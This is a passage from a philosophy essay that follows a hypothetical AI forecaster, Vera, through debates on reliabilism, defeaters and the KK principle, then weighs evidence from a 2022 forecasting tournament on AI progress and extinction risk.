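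Truetemp's device makes him think of a temperature, and he then accepts the thought. Because the thoughts are puzzling, we naturally imagine that he has to decide consciously whether to believe them, but he has nothing to base the decision on. If the thermometer had read five degrees too high, he would have accepted the resulting thoughts just as readily. Nagel concludes that accepting thoughts in this way is not a reliable process, even though an accurate device supplies them. A reliabilist can then agree that Truetemp's belief is unjustified without requiring reasons for every belief.

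An internalist can change the story so that the device makes Truetemp accept the thoughts only while the thermometer is accurate, and shuts down if the thermometer goes wrong. Nagel replies that we would no longer recognize this as consciously accepting a thought, and that our reactions to such an unfamiliar process are a poor guide. If that's right, the changed story doesn't support reliabilism either.

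Nagel's distinction applies to Vera. Her probabilities may come to her automatically, but she presumably looks them over before she relies on them, because questions about AI in 2040 are unfamiliar and a lot depends on the answers. If she would have accepted any number that came into her head, her final judgment is no more reliable than Truetemp's. When we stipulate that her method is reliable, we have to include this check, which means that a bad number would usually have struck her as wrong.

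### What Vera knows against herself

Vera is better off than Norman in one respect, because she has reasons for her forecasts. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that AI systems will be doing most software work without supervision by 2040. She can point to papers, test results and companies' plans. BonJour would ask what reason she has to think that someone who reads all this and arrives at 70% is likely to be accurate.

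It is reasonable to resist this demand in ordinary cases. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* imagines someone who is looking at a tree in good light and sees no need for a reason beyond the ones she already has. Vera's case differs because other people who read her papers arrive at 20% or 95%, while everyone else who looks at the tree also sees a tree.

Vera knows that they disagree and that confident forecasts about technology have often failed. Norman had no evidence against his reliability, but Vera has some. This makes her more like Maud, whose evidence was about people in general who claim to be clairvoyant. If Vera had also made earlier forecasts that failed, she would be like Casper too. Vera's evidence is weaker than Maud's, since some people do forecast some things well, whereas Maud had been told that nobody is clairvoyant. But it is still evidence that a well-informed person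 who feels as Vera does may easily be wrong.

Disagreement among forecasters is evidence that some of them are unreliable, even if we don't know which. Suppose ten people have read the same papers, and five put the chance near 20% and five near 70%. Whatever probability the papers support, at least five of the ten are far from it. If Vera is one of the ten, and her only reason to trust her answer over the others is that it seems right to her, she should notice that the others have the same reason to trust theirs.

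### Goldman's condition, applied to Vera

Goldman's original theory already had a condition for believers who ignore evidence against their own reliability. For a belief to be justified, a reliable process must have produced it, and the believer must have had no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief if she had used it as well.

Jones's case illustrates this condition. His parents tell him that his memories of part of his childhood are false. They are wrong, but Jones has excellent reasons to trust them, and if he had taken what they said into account, he would have stopped believing the memories. His beliefs are therefore unjustified, although his memory is reliable. The condition also makes the beliefs of Samantha, Casper and Maud unjustified, because they all have evidence that would have changed their minds if they had weighed it properly. Norman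 has no such evidence, so on this account his belief may be justified. Zalabardo reports that Goldman at first denied this, saying that Norman must have evidence against clairvoyance, but later seemed less confident of that reply.

Vera's forecast is a 70% degree of confidence, not an outright belief. To apply the condition, we have to ask whether another process would have led her to give up that figure.

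First, a reliable process must have produced the forecast, and we have stipulated that one did.

Next, there must be another process she could have used. She could have asked how often people like her turn out to be right, and moved her forecast towards 50% if the answer was discouraging. She already knows about the disagreement and the past failures, so she doesn't have to wait until 2040 or do any research.

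That process must also be reliable. Using it would make Vera's forecasts less accurate, but Goldman's condition is about types of process, and many people are in her position. Another forecaster has read just as much as Vera but is overconfident, and is right on only 60% of the occasions when he says 90%. Suppose they both replace every 90% forecast with 70%. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

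| Forecaster | How often the 90% forecasts come true | Score at 90% | Score after moving to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 90% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident forecaster | 60% | 0.33 | 0.25 |

With the change, Vera loses 0.04 and the other forecaster gains 0.08. If everyone in this position is like one of these two, the change improves the average score as long as fewer than two-thirds are like Vera. Finding the actual proportions would take records of past forecasts, but a forecaster who can't tell which group she belongs to can hardly assume that most of her colleagues are as good as Vera.

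An externalist might object that we should judge this process only by what happens when Vera uses it, and that it makes things worse in her case. But Jones would be excused on the same grounds, because trusting his parents makes things worse in his case. Anyone who says Jones's beliefs are unjustified has to judge the process over a wider range of people.

Finally, using the process would have to lead her to give up the figure of 70%. This depends on whether she has already used it. If Vera never thought about the disagreement, doing so would probably have moved her to perhaps 55%, and her forecast of 70% is unjustified. But suppose she first arrived at 85%, considered how many informed people disagree and how often such forecasts fail, and came down to 70% as a result. Using the process again would count the same evidence twice, so Goldman's condition gives no reason to reject her forecast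 in this second case, provided she gave the evidence enough weight.

BonJour himself objects to Goldman's condition with the case of Cecil, a historian who answers a question correctly by ordinary research. Cecil also owns a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly but would have been wrong this time. If he had consulted it, he would have given up his true belief, so the condition seems to make his careful research worthless. The objection shows that the condition is too broad, since Cecil has no reason to consult a crystal ball. It doesn't help Vera, because she has good reason to consider how people like her have done. A narrower version that applied only to evidence the believer already has would not count against Cecil but would still count against Vera.

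Externalists disagree about whether Goldman's condition belongs in their theory. Wallis says it looks added to handle awkward cases, because it is about evidence against a belief and not about the process that produced it. But many externalists want some condition of this kind. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that the existing reliabilist replies to both cases fail, and proposes one based on higher-order defeat, meaning defeat by evidence about how well a person's beliefs are formed. Vera's evidence is of this kind, since past failures of technology forecasts provide little evidence about software in 2040 but a good deal about how far to trust people who forecast it.

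So an externalist can deny that the first Vera is justified without accepting BonJour's view of Norman. Her method is still reliable, and her forecasts would do well if someone scored them in 2040. The same defeaters apply to a colleague who confidently says 5%, because he also knows that informed people disagree with him and that confident predictions of what technology will *not* do have often failed. The argument counts against holding a precise forecast without considering this evidence, whether the forecast is high or low.

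### What would answer the defeaters

Vera could get her justification back by finding a good reason to discount the evidence against her. Casper could do this by learning that he had run all his tests under conditions in which his power does not work. Maud could do it by learning that her friends' evidence came entirely from studies of stage magicians. Either discovery would remove the reason for doubt without proving that the person is clairvoyant. This is less than BonJour requires, and much less than knowing that one knows.

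To answer the evidence from past failures, Vera would need to point to a difference between her forecasts and the ones that failed. Perhaps most of the failures came from people who were selling the technology, or who gave a single date where she gives probabilities. She would also need reason to think the difference matters. If forecasters who gave probabilities failed just as badly, pointing out that she gives them too would not help.

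To answer the evidence from disagreement, the forecaster would need to explain why those who disagree with her are more likely than she is to have made a mistake. They may not have seen an important result, or they may mean something different by "most software work", in which case part of the disagreement is only about words. She can't argue that they must be poor forecasters because they say 20% when the right answer is 70%. The disagreement has put her own forecast in doubt, so she can't use it to decide who is reliable.

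Vera also cannot use an explanation that works equally well against her. If she says that the sceptics give low numbers because they dislike the AI companies, they can say that she gives high ones because she has spent years around people who work for them. She would need evidence that one of these influences has distorted forecasts more than the other. The most direct evidence would be a record of earlier questions on which she and the sceptics disagreed and whose answers are now known, but all of Vera's questions are still open.

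## If a forecaster knows, can she know that she knows?

Suppose Vera has given enough weight to the disagreement among forecasters and to the failures of earlier ones, so that nothing defeats her forecasts. She flatly predicts that no hospital will run entirely on AI systems before 2040. Suppose also that the first such hospital will open in 2050. Vera's prediction is then true and comes from a reliable method, so many externalists would say that she already knows it in 2026. But neither she nor anyone else is in a position to know that her method is reliable.

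All of this is hard to reconcile with the *KK principle*, named after the K that logicians write for "knows". According to this principle, whoever knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. If Vera is in a position to know that she knows her prediction, it seems she should also be able to work out that her method is good.

The problem arises only for flat predictions. A 70% degree of confidence isn't true or false, so Vera can't know it the way she can know that a hospital won't open. She might know that her evidence makes an event about 70% likely, but then the same questions would arise about that claim.

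### Hintikka's version and a weaker one

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka defended a stronger version, on which whoever knows something actually knows that she knows it (Kp → KKp). The principle applies to this further knowledge too, so she must know that she knows that she knows it, and so on without end.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs Hintikka's reasoning about a very demanding kind of knowledge. Hintikka calls evidence *conclusive* if no further inquiry could give the person who has it a reason to stop believing what it supports. Suppose Vera's evidence leaves open the possibility that she doesn't know her prediction is true. Then further inquiry might reveal that she doesn't know it, which would give her a reason to stop believing it, so her evidence isn't conclusive. So if knowledge requires conclusive evidence,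 anyone who knows something can rule out that she doesn't know it.

Hardly anyone has conclusive evidence about 2040. Hintikka thought the standard looked unrealistically high, and he worried that conclusive evidence would end discussion, which scientists ought to encourage. In everyday life, people claim to know things about the future, such as that a colleague will retire in June, on much weaker evidence. Philosophers now mostly argue about whether KK holds for this ordinary kind of knowledge.

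Hintikka's version is too strong for ordinary knowledge. A small child can know that her cup is on the table before she has any concept of knowledge, and an adult may never have asked herself whether she knows where her cup is. The weaker version requires only that the knower be *in a position* to know that she knows, which avoids these cases. It also fits Brandom's pottery specialist, who doesn't know that she knows which shards are Toltec but could have found out by counting how often the tests agreed with her.

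### From a known prediction to a reliable method

The argument that connects KK with Vera's reliability has four steps.

1. Vera knows that no fully automated hospital will open before 2040.
2. By KK, she is in a position to know that she knows this.
3. She knows that nobody can know something by an unreliable method.
4. She can deduce from 2 and 3 that her method is reliable. People can come to know what they deduce from things they know, so she is in a position to know that her method is reliable.

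We stipulated that Vera is not in a position to know that her method is reliable, so something in the argument is false. If we keep KK, the requirement of reliability and the rule about deduction, we have to give up step 1. Vera then doesn't know that the hospital will open after 2039, even though her belief is true and comes from a reliable method. The same goes for everything else she predicts by that method. BonJour reached a similar conclusion about Norman, but this argument doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to a story about clairvoyance.

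A forecaster who had never thought about what knowledge requires couldn't make the deduction in step 3, so KK would allow her to know her predictions without being able to know that she is reliable. It would be strange if Vera could lose her knowledge by studying epistemology. A defender of KK might reply that both forecasters are in a position to know that knowledge requires a reliable method, because anyone can work that out by reflection.

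Even if the argument succeeds, Vera's method is as reliable as it was before. She is also still an expert on the truth-ratio account, because that account counts true beliefs whether or not they amount to knowledge.

KK also concerns only what the knower herself can find out. It doesn't imply that the migraine sufferer's colleagues, who haven't seen his diary, can find out what he can. So even if Vera knew her prediction was true and KK were true, it would follow only that *Vera* could know she was reliable. A minister might still be unable to tell her from a rival who expects the first automated hospital in 2032.

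### Does externalism refute KK?

Many externalists respond to the four steps by accepting that Vera knows and rejecting KK. They often treat the rejection of KK as an immediate consequence of their view. They reason that knowledge depends partly on reliability, and a person needn't know that she is reliable, so she can know something without knowing that she knows it.

In 2013 the philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Water is H₂O, but a child can know that there is water in her glass without knowing that there is H₂O in it. Similarly, even if knowledge is just true belief reached by a reliable method, Vera might not realize this, so she might know that she knows her prediction without knowing that she is reliable.

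We can close the gap by choosing someone who has realized that knowledge requires a reliable method. Imagine an externalist philosopher who has realized this. She knows that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma and believes that she knows it, but she doesn't know whether her own method was reliable. If she knew that she knew the capital, she could deduce that her method was reliable, and then she would know that too. So she doesn't know that she knows the capital. One possible person like this is enough to refute KK, at least the version that covers everyone who believes that she knows.

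An argument in the other direction, from internalism to KK, would be weaker. KK is a claim about everyone, so the argument would have to assume that *everyone* knows the correct theory of knowledge.

The repaired argument reverses the argument about Vera. Its premise is that someone knows a fact, understands what knowledge requires and can't know that she is reliable, and its conclusion is that KK is false. A defender of KK concludes from KK that no such person can exist. The argument is therefore useful to people who are already confident that Vera, or the philosopher, knows something, but it gives a defender of KK no new reason to reject it.

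Reliabilism may also make it far too easy to know that one knows. Suppose Vera adopts the rule "whenever I believe something, believe also that I know it". If all her beliefs are in fact knowledge, the rule produces only true beliefs. It is then a reliable method, and a reliabilist seems forced to say that she knows that she knows, although she has no evidence for it. Her overconfident colleague can adopt the same rule with just as little evidence, and he will often be wrong. The rule would give Vera more true beliefs, but it wouldn't help her check whether she is overconfident too.

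### When will the hospital open?

The most influential argument against KK comes from Timothy Williamson, who introduced its central idea in *Inexact knowledge* (1992) and developed it in a book in 2000. Knowledge gained by estimating needs a *margin for error*. If there are exactly 20,000 people in a stadium, someone looking down from the top row might know that there are more than 10,000. She can't know by looking that there are more than 19,999, even if she believes it, because she would have falsely believed the same thing if one person had stayed at home.

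Forecasts of dates also need a margin. The automated hospital will open in 2050, but a quicker licensing decision could have brought it forward to 2049, and Vera's evidence in 2026 would have been the same. So she can't know then that it will open later than 2049. More generally, she can know that it will open later than a given year only if it will also open later than the following year. This assumption is modest, because one year is a very small margin for a forecast like this.

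In the last week of December 2026, Vera surely knows that the hospital will open after 2026. If KK is true, she is in a position to know that she knows this. She also knows about the margin, so she knows that she could know the hospital will open after 2026 only if it will open after 2027. She can therefore deduce, and so know, that it will open after 2027.

She can repeat these steps, starting from 2027, and conclude that the hospital will open later than 2028. After 74 rounds she has gone from "not this year" to "not this century". But the hospital will open in 2050, so her conclusion is false and she can't know it. Even if the hospital were going to open in 2150, she couldn't have ruled out this century without looking at any evidence about the rest of it. Williamson concludes that KK is false.

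He uses similar reasoning about sensations. A person feels freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. If she could always know when she felt cold, this reasoning would imply that she still feels cold at noon, when she is hot. If people can't always know that they feel cold, it would be surprising if they could always know that they know something.

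The old puzzle of the surprise examination provides some independent support. A teacher announces that she will give one some day this term. Her pupils reason that it can't be on the last day, because they would expect it by the evening before. They then rule out the second-to-last day in the same way, and eventually every day of term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each step requires the pupils to know that they will know that the previous step works, so the argument needs more and more levels of knowledge. If the pupils can manage only a few levels, that would explain why the argument looks sound for the last day or two but absurd by the tenth day from the end.

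Someone who wants to keep KK can instead reject the premise that knowledge needs a margin, as Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh do. In their example, a man drinks pure water next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, which she nearly did, she would have put a tasteless poison in his glass. They say that he knows he is drinking pure water, although he could easily have been wrong. But the danger in this case comes from someone else's luck. Vera can't tell 2049 from 2050 on any evidence she has, so it's harder to believe that she can know without a margin.

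A defender could also say that Vera doesn't know about her margin, but any sensible forecaster would admit that she can't predict the exact year a hospital will open decades from now.

The long chain of deductions may be a better target for a defender of KK. If ordinary knowledge allows a small risk of error, the risks add up as Vera adds premises. If each of 74 premises had an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them were true would be only 48%. Vera might therefore stop knowing her conclusions at some point in the chain, even though no single step looks bad. A defender who makes this objection can still accept the four-step argument about Vera's reliability, because it involves only one deduction.

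### How much the margin argument proves

Even if Williamson is right, KK fails only when the truth lies close enough to what a person believes. The table gives the strongest claims Vera could know if the hospital opens in 2050, assuming she knows the size of her margin.

| Margin for error | She can know it will open later than | She can know that she knows it will open later than |
|---|---|---|
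| 1 year | 2048 | 2047 |
| 5 years | 2044 | 2039 |
| 10 years | 2039 | 2029 |

Vera predicts that the hospital will open later than 2039. With a margin of one or five years, the argument allows her to know that she knows this. With a more realistic margin of ten years, she could just about know it but couldn't know that she knows it.

A good track record wouldn't remove this limit. A forecaster with hundreds of scored predictions could know that her method is reliable and that it needs a margin of ten years, but she still couldn't know that *this* prediction falls inside the margin. She would know that she is reliable without knowing that she knows where the hospital stands in relation to 2040. Vera's main difficulty, though, is that she doesn't have the evidence to show that her method is reliable.

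### Greco's externalist KK

Some externalists accept KK. Daniel Greco argued in 2014 that knowing is a matter of carrying information, roughly as a thermometer carries information about the temperature. On his account, Vera knows her prediction if circumstances are normal and she is in a state that, in normal circumstances, people are in only when the prediction is true.

KK follows from this account. In normal circumstances, circumstances are trivially normal. So if Vera's state normally guarantees that her prediction is true, it also normally guarantees that she meets both conditions for knowing it. By being in that state, she therefore also knows that she knows. She needs no evidence that circumstances are normal, which is why the account looks externalist.

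Greco's account makes knowledge too easy. Suppose Aneri looks at a clock in Milan's central station at 12:05. Italian station clocks are normally right, but this one has stopped and shows 12:05 only by luck. Aneri knows that she has hands, so on Greco's account circumstances must be normal. She therefore also knows the time, even though she read it from a stopped clock.

Greco could say that circumstances can be normal for knowing one thing and abnormal for knowing another. Aneri's are normal for feeling her hands but not for reading that clock. But then his argument for KK has a gap, because circumstances might be normal for knowing something but not for knowing that one knows it. In dim light, a person may be able to see that a cloth is red but not whether it is scarlet or crimson. Critics of KK will say that knowing that one knows is like seeing that the cloth is scarlet, and Greco would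 need a further argument to show that it isn't.

It is also hard to say what normal circumstances would be for a forecast about hospitals in 2040, since nobody has similar cases with known outcomes. If we grant that Vera's circumstances are normal, Greco's account implies that she can know that she knows her prediction. She could then deduce that her method is reliable before any of her forecasts can be checked.

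### Looking at the world instead of oneself

In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow defend KK by asking how people find out what they know. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about world politics, not about herself. Das and Salow think people can learn what they know in the same way. For example, someone packing for a holiday wonders whether she needs her address book to send postcards. She remembers where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows their addresses.

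The forecaster has followed the rule "if *p*, believe that you know that *p*". When a person applies this rule to something she knows, the resulting belief is always true. Deduction from what one knows also always leads to true beliefs, and most philosophers think it is a way of gaining knowledge. Das and Salow therefore suggest that anyone who knows something, and can apply the rule to it, is in a position to know that she knows it.

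They test this against a version of Williamson's argument. Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees by eye, with a margin of five inches. Looking at a tree 100 inches tall, he can know that it is at least 95 inches tall, and by the rule he concludes that he knows this. But he could easily have drawn the same conclusion about a 98-inch tree, and he would have been wrong, because he could have known only that it was at least 93 inches tall. So it seems that he doesn't know that he knows.

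Das and Salow reply that a possible mistake counts against a belief only if the person would have formed the false belief on the same basis. They say Magoo's actual basis is applying the rule to something he *knows*. With the shorter tree, he would have applied it to something he merely believed, so that mistake doesn't count.

Das and Salow argue by analogy with deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and deduces that there is a sheep or a cow there. A moment earlier, the sheep nearly escaped. If it had escaped, someone would have stopped her from looking and told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have made the same deduction. She still knows that there is a sheep or a cow, so we have to ignore the case in which she would have started from a false belief. Das and Salow think we should treat Magoo's rule in the same way.

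An opponent can say that the woman's basis was a deduction from something she *saw*. That description also excludes the false report, but it doesn't help Magoo, who would have been looking at the shorter tree too. Das and Salow reject it because it includes a detail that doesn't help explain why her conclusion is true. This is a subtle reason to rest KK on, and they acknowledge that an opponent could refuse to treat the two kinds of inference alike.

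The method has an obvious weakness for Vera. She asks whether she knows that no automated hospital will open before 2040, thinks about hospitals, concludes that none will, and infers that she knows it. Her rival thinks about hospitals, concludes that one will open in 2032, and infers that he knows it. If Vera did know to start with, she is following the rule and he is only trying to follow it, but neither can detect this difference.

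Das and Salow also make an exception for people who lose their knowledge when they ask whether they have it. Someone may remember that Germany won the 2014 World Cup, but start to wonder how good her memory is as soon as she asks whether she knows it. Vera is aware of how often forecasts about technology have failed, so she has more reason than most people to start wondering.

### "Even if I don't know it"

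Dorst's *Abominable KK Failures* defends KK by starting from something people can't sensibly say. Kim, an unconfident pupil in an exam, knows that Padua is in Italy. Suppose that KK fails and she isn't in a position to know that she knows it.

Dorst first assumes that if KK can fail, it can fail for someone who is sure of exactly what she is in a position to know. If Kim is such a person, she is sure that Padua is in Italy but not sure that she knows it.

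His other assumption is about conditionals. If you are sure it will rain and think it might be cold, you should be sure that if it's cold, it will rain. Likewise, Kim is sure that Padua is in Italy and thinks she might not know it, so she should be sure that *if she doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy*. Since she is sure only of things she can know, she can know this conditional too. Many philosophers hold that people may assert what they know, so she should be able to say, "Even if I don't know it, Padua is in Italy."

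That is an odd thing to say about oneself, although the teacher could naturally say it about Kim. It would also lead Kim to accept a strange bet. The bet is off if she knows that Padua is in Italy. If she doesn't know, she wins one cent if Padua is in Italy and loses a dollar if it isn't. She should accept, because she is sure that even if she doesn't know it, Padua is in Italy. But the bet is on only if she doesn't know, and then it would be foolish to risk a dollar to win a cent.

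If KK is true, anyone entitled to be sure of something is also entitled to be sure that she knows it, so she can't leave open that she doesn't. "Whether or not I know it, Padua is in Italy" doesn't seem to be odd just because its two halves are unrelated, a possibility Dorst considers. "Whether or not Quebec is in Canada, Padua is in Italy" also has unrelated halves, but it's a good reply to someone who keeps changing the subject to Quebec. The sentence about knowing isn't a good reply even to someone who asks whether you know that Padua is in Italy.

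Vera would be in the same position if she said, "Even if I don't know it, no automated hospital will open before 2040." But Dorst's argument is weaker for predictions than for geography. Many people think a woman can know she will be at work tomorrow even though she can't rule out dying tonight. If she can, Dorst's assumptions imply that she could be sure that if she dies tonight, she will be at work tomorrow. Dorst thinks we should deny that people have this kind of knowledge, but grants that philosophers who accept it may not be persuaded by his argument.

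If Vera knows her prediction, she probably knows it in this less demanding way, because she can't rule out that an eccentric billionaire will open an automated hospital in 2035. Anyone who thinks she must rule this out to know her prediction will say that she doesn't know it, whatever they think about KK. If we don't require her to rule it out, we have already accepted the kind of knowledge to which Dorst's argument may not apply.

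### Recent disagreements

Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, argue that the existence of people who deny KK is enough to refute it. Their character Dudley says he knows he has hands, but doesn't know that he knows that he knows it, and so on through a hundred levels. He says only what he believes, and he never believes anything he knows to be false. If Hintikka's version of KK were true and Dudley knew he had hands, he would know that his claim about the hundred levels was false. So a defender of KK would have to say that Dudley doesn't know he has hands.

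The weaker version doesn't require Dudley to know all this, only to be in a position to know it. Goldstein and Hawthorne challenge a principle of this kind with the example of Justine, who has read a series of excellent papers against KK. She has good evidence that she isn't in a position to know the claim about a hundred levels. Even if she is in that position, she can't come to know that she is just by deciding to believe it. Vera might be like Justine if she has read BonJour and found him convincing. She would then have evidence that she doesn't know her prediction, even if the prediction remained well supported. A defender could exempt people who have misleading evidence about what knowledge is, but the principle would then not apply to many philosophers.

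A weaker claim is that whoever knows something could *possibly* know that she knows it. This is false if "possibly" means "at some later time", because there are things people once knew that nobody will ever find out. Other meanings are more promising, but San argues in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability* that even a principle about mere possibility faces a version of the margin argument.

Other philosophers have looked for a position between KK and its complete rejection. On Williamson's picture, each level of knowledge uses up some of the margin, so it can seem that nobody knows anything at every level. Goldstein has argued that people know some things at every level and other things only at the first few, but his account gives up the margin principle, which says that inexact knowledge needs a margin. *Knowing to infinity* (Fiat 2025) shows that the same mixed view is consistent with that principle.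 Vera might know simple facts about today's hospitals at every level, but have at most one level of knowledge about hospitals in 2040.

### What each verdict means for Vera

Suppose first that KK is true because knowledge is very demanding, as it is on Hintikka's account. Then Vera doesn't know that the hospital will open after 2039. She has a true belief, formed by a good method, and she would do better to say "I think so" than "I know". The same is true of almost everyone who makes long-range predictions about AI, including those whose predictions turn out to be right.

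KK might instead be true because it is easy to know that one knows, as Greco, and Das and Salow, suggest. If Vera knows her prediction, she can then know that she knows it and deduce that her method is reliable. So we described her wrongly at the start. Either she doesn't know her prediction, or she is in a position to know that she is reliable, even without any results. The second option stretches the meaning of "confirm", because she would reach her conclusion by the same steps as her rival and couldn't use it to persuade him or anyone else.

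If KK is false, Vera may know that her prediction is true without being able to know that she knows it. Her knowledge, like her expertise, could go unrecognized. Someone in 2050 could correctly say that she had known all along, but in 2026 she would have to admit that, for all she can tell, she is only guessing well.

Vera's prediction would not necessarily be safer to act on if she also knew that she knew it. Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn’t Better Knowledge* gives the example of a fire-safety officer who counts 350 people in a lecture room where the limit is 355. Her count is exactly right, but she could easily have been wrong by up to five, so she knows only that there are between 345 and 355 people. She doesn't know that she knows this, because for all she knows there are 355, and in that case the most she could know is that there are between 340 and 360.

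She asks a completely trustworthy oracle whether she miscounted by between one and five, and the oracle says no. She can now combine this with her count and work out that there are exactly 350 people. She can also know that she knows it, through a great many levels, and so she has all those levels of knowledge that the room is within the limit. But the oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 360 people. If she had good reason to count again before she asked, she still has good reason to do so now. (Salow adjusts the example to meet the worry that the oracle's answer should make her doubt her count.)

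Salow suggests that one piece of knowledge is better than another if it would have survived greater changes in the circumstances. For Vera, this means asking how much faster AI could have developed, or how much more willing regulators could have been, before her prediction about the hospital turned out false. A minister deciding whether to keep training nurses would want to know that too, and she could ask it without first settling whether KK is true.

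## What do past forecasts show about who is reliable on AI?

Unlike Vera, many real forecasters have made predictions about AI that covered only the next few years, and anyone can now compare those predictions with what happened.

The oldest evidence is published guesses about when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whenever they were writing. The experts' dates resembled those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed. This is a reason to distrust expert opinion on the question in general, but it doesn't show which individuals to trust, because most of them made only one such prediction and many of the dates hadn't arrived. To compare individuals, we need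 many people to answer the same questions, and we need to know the correct answers.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and describes it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war or pandemics. They gave probabilities for human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and answered dozens of questions with nearer deadlines. They also wrote out their reasons, and the organizers paid bonuses to those who persuaded others. *Improving judgments of existential risk* had proposed tournaments of this kind, which would keep scoring people on short-term accuracy while trying new ways to make progress on long-term disputes.

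The experts were not a random sample of their professions. A reader commenting on the Institute's announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. The results therefore apply to experts who were willing to spend months on such a project.

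The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. This comparison uses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025, which concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

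Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%. The tournament is therefore good evidence that its participants were better short-range forecasters than most people, but it didn't show which group to prefer.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Anyone can apply a rule to old data to see how well it would have done, which is an advantage rules have over people. But neither rule can predict when a trend will break, which is what people most want to know about AI.

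The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Weak evidence suggested that the median also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend. A government would have gained far more accuracy by using the median than by carefully choosing between superforecasters and experts.

### Four results that surprised both groups

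The two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions, but on the four about AI, both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of these questions were about benchmarks for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and the ratio between them.

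| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups did much worse than they would have by always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Based on the probabilities in the table, the experts scored about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82.

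If the four outcomes were independent, we could compare the groups by multiplying the probabilities each gave to those outcomes. The product is about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the groups would then be more than 98% confident that the experts' probabilities were better.

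But the outcomes aren't independent. Between 2022 and 2025, companies trained much larger language models and found ways to make them reason for longer, which raised scores on many kinds of tests. A superforecaster who had underestimated this general progress would have been wrong about all four outcomes for that one reason. If the outcomes were completely dependent, so that fast progress would produce all four and slow progress none, the four results would count as one. The experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, so the evidence would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between 2.5 and 65, but we can't calculate it because the table doesn't show how likely each forecaster would have thought the other outcomes were after learning about the first.

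Even a large ratio doesn't necessarily indicate skill. An enthusiast who has read nothing and gives 60% to any AI achievement he is asked about would have given these four a joint probability of 13%. He would have beaten the experts by about 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters. We would have to ask him about achievements that did not happen to find out that he has no special insight.

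The questions about climate technology provide something like this test for experts. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

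These were different experts, so the AI specialists didn't necessarily share the others' optimism. But people may generally expect too much of the technology they work on, and the AI specialists may have been closer to the truth because AI happened to move unusually fast. Or they may have seen something the superforecasters missed. Four related outcomes aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

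They also bear only indirectly on extinction. A forecaster can expect rapid progress on mathematics tests and still think people will keep control of the systems that pass them.

### Telling 3% from 0.4%

In the tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. It would be very hard to tell which figure was better, even with far more evidence than we will ever get.

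Suppose many separate civilizations like ours each develop AI once, and either 3% or 0.4% of them die out as a result. Each extinction we observed would multiply the odds in favour of 3% by 0.03/0.004, or 7.5. Each survival would multiply the odds in favour of 0.4% by 0.996/0.97, or about 1.027. A single extinction would therefore be strong evidence for the higher figure, while it would take 114 survivals in a row to get evidence favouring the lower one by 20 to 1.

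To find out how many civilizations we would need on average, we can add logarithms instead of multiplying odds. The target is ln 20, which is about 3.00. If 3% is right, the average civilization contributes

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.004) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.996) ≈ 0.0348,

so we would need about 86 civilizations, of which two or three would have died out. If 0.4% is right, the average contribution towards the lower figure is

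0.004 × ln(0.004/0.03) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.97) ≈ 0.0183,

so we would need about 164.

We can observe only one AI transition. If humanity survives until 2100, someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should become 50.7% confident in the lower one.

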